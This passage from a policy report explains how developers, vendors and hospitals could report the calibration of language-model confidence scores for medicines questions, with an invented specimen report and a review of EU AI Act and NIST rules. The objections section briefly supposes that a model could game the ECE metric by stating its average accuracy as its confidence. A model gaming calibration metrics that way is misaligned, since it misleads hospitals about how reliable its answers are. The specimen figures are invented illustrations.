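| Intervals | A range for the gap, with no winner named unless it excludes zero | Of 13 apparent changes in which signal ranked answers better, 5 could have been chance |

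They also warn that when one model checks another's answers, a threshold set on the first model's own answers doesn't carry over.

The checklist covers the measurement protocol well, and a hospital could use most of it to question a vendor. It has no entry for question type, because Kim and Kang designed it to compare signals, so a developer could complete every line and still publish only an average across all types.

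### What a developer should publish

A report that a deployer could use would combine the checklist with results for each type of question. It would contain:

- a file with one row per test question, giving its type, the model's answer, the unrounded confidence score and the grade
- the exact prompt, settings and correctness rule
- the dated version of the model and its reasoning effort
- the number of right answers for each type of question at each level of confidence, with refusals counted separately
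- results before and after post-training, under the same protocol
- the subjects, languages and uses that the developer did not test
- how much notice customers will get before the model changes.

The file matters most, because its users can choose their own bins, compute any metric and sort the questions into types that suit their work. They can also regrade the answers, which a hospital would need to do if its standard for correctness were stricter than the developer's.

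The comparison of calibration before and after post-training is less useful to a hospital, which never uses the base model. It would mainly help vendors and researchers find out where overconfidence comes from. OpenAI published such a comparison for GPT-4, so it is feasible for a commercial model.

Developers should announce a model's replacement early enough for a new test to be completed. If pharmacists grade ten answers each working day, 200 answers take them four weeks. Google allowed two weeks before redirecting requests from Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon, which would be too short for such a test.

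### What integrators should pass on and deployers should send back

The developer's report describes a model without the vendor's changes. The vendor should therefore repeat the test on the finished product and give buyers the results in the same format. It should also tell them:

- which underlying model and version the product uses, and when either changes
- what subjects and languages the fine-tuning data covered
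- how the product calculates its confidence score, including any recalibration map and the answers used to fit it
- which search program and documents were in place during the test.

A vendor that wants to keep its system prompt secret can show it to buyers under a confidentiality agreement. Or it can give the prompt a version number and announce every change, which is enough for a hospital to know when to test again.

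The hospital should tell the vendor how many answers it graded and how many were right, for each type of question and level of confidence. It should include the product version, the dates and the rule it used to decide whether an answer was right. It should also say how it chose the answers, since a sample from the pharmacist's queue would make the product look worse than it is. With these counts from several hospitals, the vendor can tell whether a problem affects one site or all of them.

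### A specimen report

This specimen describes an invented model. To keep the arithmetic short, the model states only two levels of confidence, 92% and 55%.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-5, version of November 3, 2026, medium reasoning effort |
| Questions | 2,040 typed questions about medicines, in English, written by hospital pharmacists |
| Refusals | 40, left out of the figures below |
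| Prompt | Full text attached; one question at a time, no retrieved documents |
| Confidence signal | A percentage that the model writes after its answer |
| Correctness rule | Two pharmacists accept the drug, dose, route and interval; a third settles disagreements |
| Overall results | Accuracy 78%, mean confidence 79%, ECE 0.01 (ten equal bins), Brier score 0.138, AUROC 0.76 |
| Post-training | ECE of token confidence 0.03 before and 0.09 after |
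| Not tested | Newborns, cancer drugs, other languages, follow-up questions, use with retrieved documents |
| Changes | 60 days' notice, with this test repeated on the new version |

The next table gives the right answers for each type of question. It also includes later results from the vendor's product and one hospital, both for answers that clear the 0.80 threshold.

| Type of question | Developer, 92% confidence | Developer, 55% confidence | Vendor, displayed answers | Hospital, displayed answers |
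|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult doses | 760 of 800 (95%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Children's doses | 160 of 200 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 88 of 100 (88%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Interactions | 270 of 300 (90%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 135 of 150 (90%) | 44 of 60 (73%) |

The model may make too many errors for a children's hospital, even though its overall ECE of 0.01 looks excellent and 91.5% of the answers with 92% confidence are right. Such a hospital might expect 80% of its displayed answers to be about children's doses, where the model's accuracy is 80%, and 20% to be about interactions, where it is 90%. The expected accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 82%. If the hospital accepts at most 10% errors, it should not use this model with a threshold of 0.80 unless the vendor's product does better.

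The vendor's and hospital's columns help locate a fault. The product does somewhat better than the bare model on children's doses, perhaps because it retrieves the right page. On interactions, the hospital's accuracy is 17 points below the vendor's, too large a gap to be due to chance. Adult doses show no such drop, so the hospital could start by checking its own pages on interactions and whether its pharmacists grade those answers more strictly.

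### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Developers and vendors don't have to publish anything like this specimen. The closest legal requirements are in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These systems include those for listed uses, such as education and law enforcement, and products such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment.

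The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in July 2026. It took effect on July 27, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 to regulated products. The later date applies to the medicines assistant if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

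*Article 15* of the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and obliges providers (here, the vendor) to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, adds known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups of people. It also requires, "where applicable", information that helps deployers interpret the output. Neither article mentions calibration, but a vendor that displays a score of 0.80 could hardly explain it properly without saying how often such answers are right.

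The Act doesn't prescribe a metric either. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that "accuracy" in the Act means how well a system performs its intended task, not just the share of correct outputs. Providers must list their metrics and justify them in technical documentation. The researchers describe a skin cancer app with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it would be nearly as accurate. They recommend reporting metrics separately so that a good result on one doesn't obscure a bad result on another. The same reasoning supports reporting calibration beside accuracy, but a provider could justify other metrics and leave calibration out.

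A European technical standard could fill this gap. Work on a part about accuracy began on August 4, 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. According to StandICT.eu's page of the same name, that part will contain requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the EU's standards to describe procedures and let providers decide how much accuracy is enough. A procedure for reporting calibration would fit that approach.

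### What model developers must tell vendors

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. *Article 53* requires developers to document their evaluation results, but they have to give these only to the authorities, on request. Developers must also give vendors enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The minimum list in *Annex XII* covers matters such as intended tasks, architecture, input formats and training data, but not evaluation results, accuracy or calibration. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

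Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* has no entry for calibration or other evaluation results. The form marks which entries go to vendors and which go only to authorities. The description of the training process, including post-training, goes only to authorities. One entry that would help a hospital's vendor requires the developer of a fine-tuned model to name the model and version it started from.

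Fine-tuning can also make a vendor legally responsible for a general-purpose model. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a test under which a modification can create a new model if it uses a third as much computing power as the original training. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, yet it can make calibration much worse, as it did in the multilingual tests. The computing-power test therefore can't identify the changes that matter for calibration. Even above that threshold, the code's *Transparency Chapter* limits the vendor's documentation duties to the modification.

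*Article 25* covers changes to whole systems. A company or hospital takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A hospital that turned a general chatbot into a high-risk medical product could become its provider. Since July 2026, the article has required the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and to give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

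This provision is the most likely to bring a calibration problem to a vendor's attention, but it covers only known limitations. A company would have to disclose overconfidence on children's doses only if it had measured it.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the supplier of the model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. Providers could use the agreements to demand confidence scores, test results and notice of changes. The Omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026 on responsibilities and substantial modifications.

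### NIST guidance and health research

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), advises organisations to measure performance under conditions similar to deployment and to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development. That is close to what the hospital needs, but neither recommendation mentions calibration. NIST is revising the framework.

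NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 31, 2026, proposes voluntary practices for testing language models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also from NIST, warns that benchmark reports may confuse different kinds of performance or misstate their uncertainty. Calibration figures have the same problems when a study reports ranking quality as calibration or gives an ECE from 100 answers without an uncertainty interval.

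Medical research has the most explicit guidance. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for publishing studies of clinical prediction models, lists calibration among the aspects of performance to report. It would apply to a study of the Epic sepsis model. But it covers only research papers about models that predict a patient's condition or outcome, so a vendor selling an assistant that answers typed questions could ignore it.

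### Objections to disclosure

Measuring calibration would add little to the cost of tests that developers already run. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks already supply the grades, and at GPT-6 Astra's prices, adding a stated confidence percentage to 10,000 answers would cost about $5. Typed medical questions would cost more to test because people have to grade the answers. If two pharmacists each spend three minutes on every one of 2,000 answers, the work takes 200 hours in total. A large developer can afford that for a few important subjects, but a small vendor might have to test fewer questions or share the work with its customers.

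If developers publish their test questions, later models can be trained on them, and high confidence may then only reflect memorized answers. Developers can avoid this by publishing each question's type, confidence score and grade without the question or answer. Outsiders then can't check the grading, so an independent evaluator should see the full set, and the developer can release old questions when it replaces them. Withholding the results for each question on a benchmark that is already public doesn't keep its questions out of training data.

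Publishing a number also gives developers a reason to optimize it. The easiest way to improve an ECE is to have the model state its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, and separate figures for each type of question don't fully prevent this. In the specimen, the model is right on 88% of questions about adult doses, 65% about children's doses and 70% about interactions. If it simply stated those three percentages, its ECE would be zero for every type. But it would display all 1,000 answers about adult doses, including 120 errors, whereas the specimen's model displays 800 with 40 errors. The Brier score would worsen from 0.138 to 0.161. Developers should therefore report the Brier score for each type of question, and outside evaluators should test subjects that the developer didn't announce in advance.

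A good report could also persuade a hospital to skip its own test. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, which did much worse at Michigan than Epic had reported. A list of untested uses helps only if buyers read it, so it should appear beside the main result. The vendor's contract could also require a local test before anyone sets a threshold. Withholding the figures wouldn't remove the risk, since buyers would then rely on accuracy scores or a vendor's demonstration.

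Hospitals can't publish patients' questions, but they can share the counts in the specimen, which contain no questions or answers. Very small groups could still identify someone, such as a single newborn on a named ward in a given week, so a hospital should combine groups with fewer than about ten answers before sharing them. A hospital may also worry that a record of errors will be used against it in court. Reporting through a shared testing body that publishes only combined results would reduce that risk but also hide differences between hospitals.

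Developers have a better reason to be careful with token probabilities. A competitor can train a copy of a model on its answers, and the copy can learn more if the training data includes the probabilities of alternative tokens. This risk is a reason not to give every customer unlimited access to those probabilities, but it is little reason to withhold a calibration report, which needs one score per answer from a few thousand test questions. A developer could also offer vendors a single confidence score for each whole answer instead of token probabilities. The hospital could set and test a threshold on that score, and a competitor would learn much less from it.
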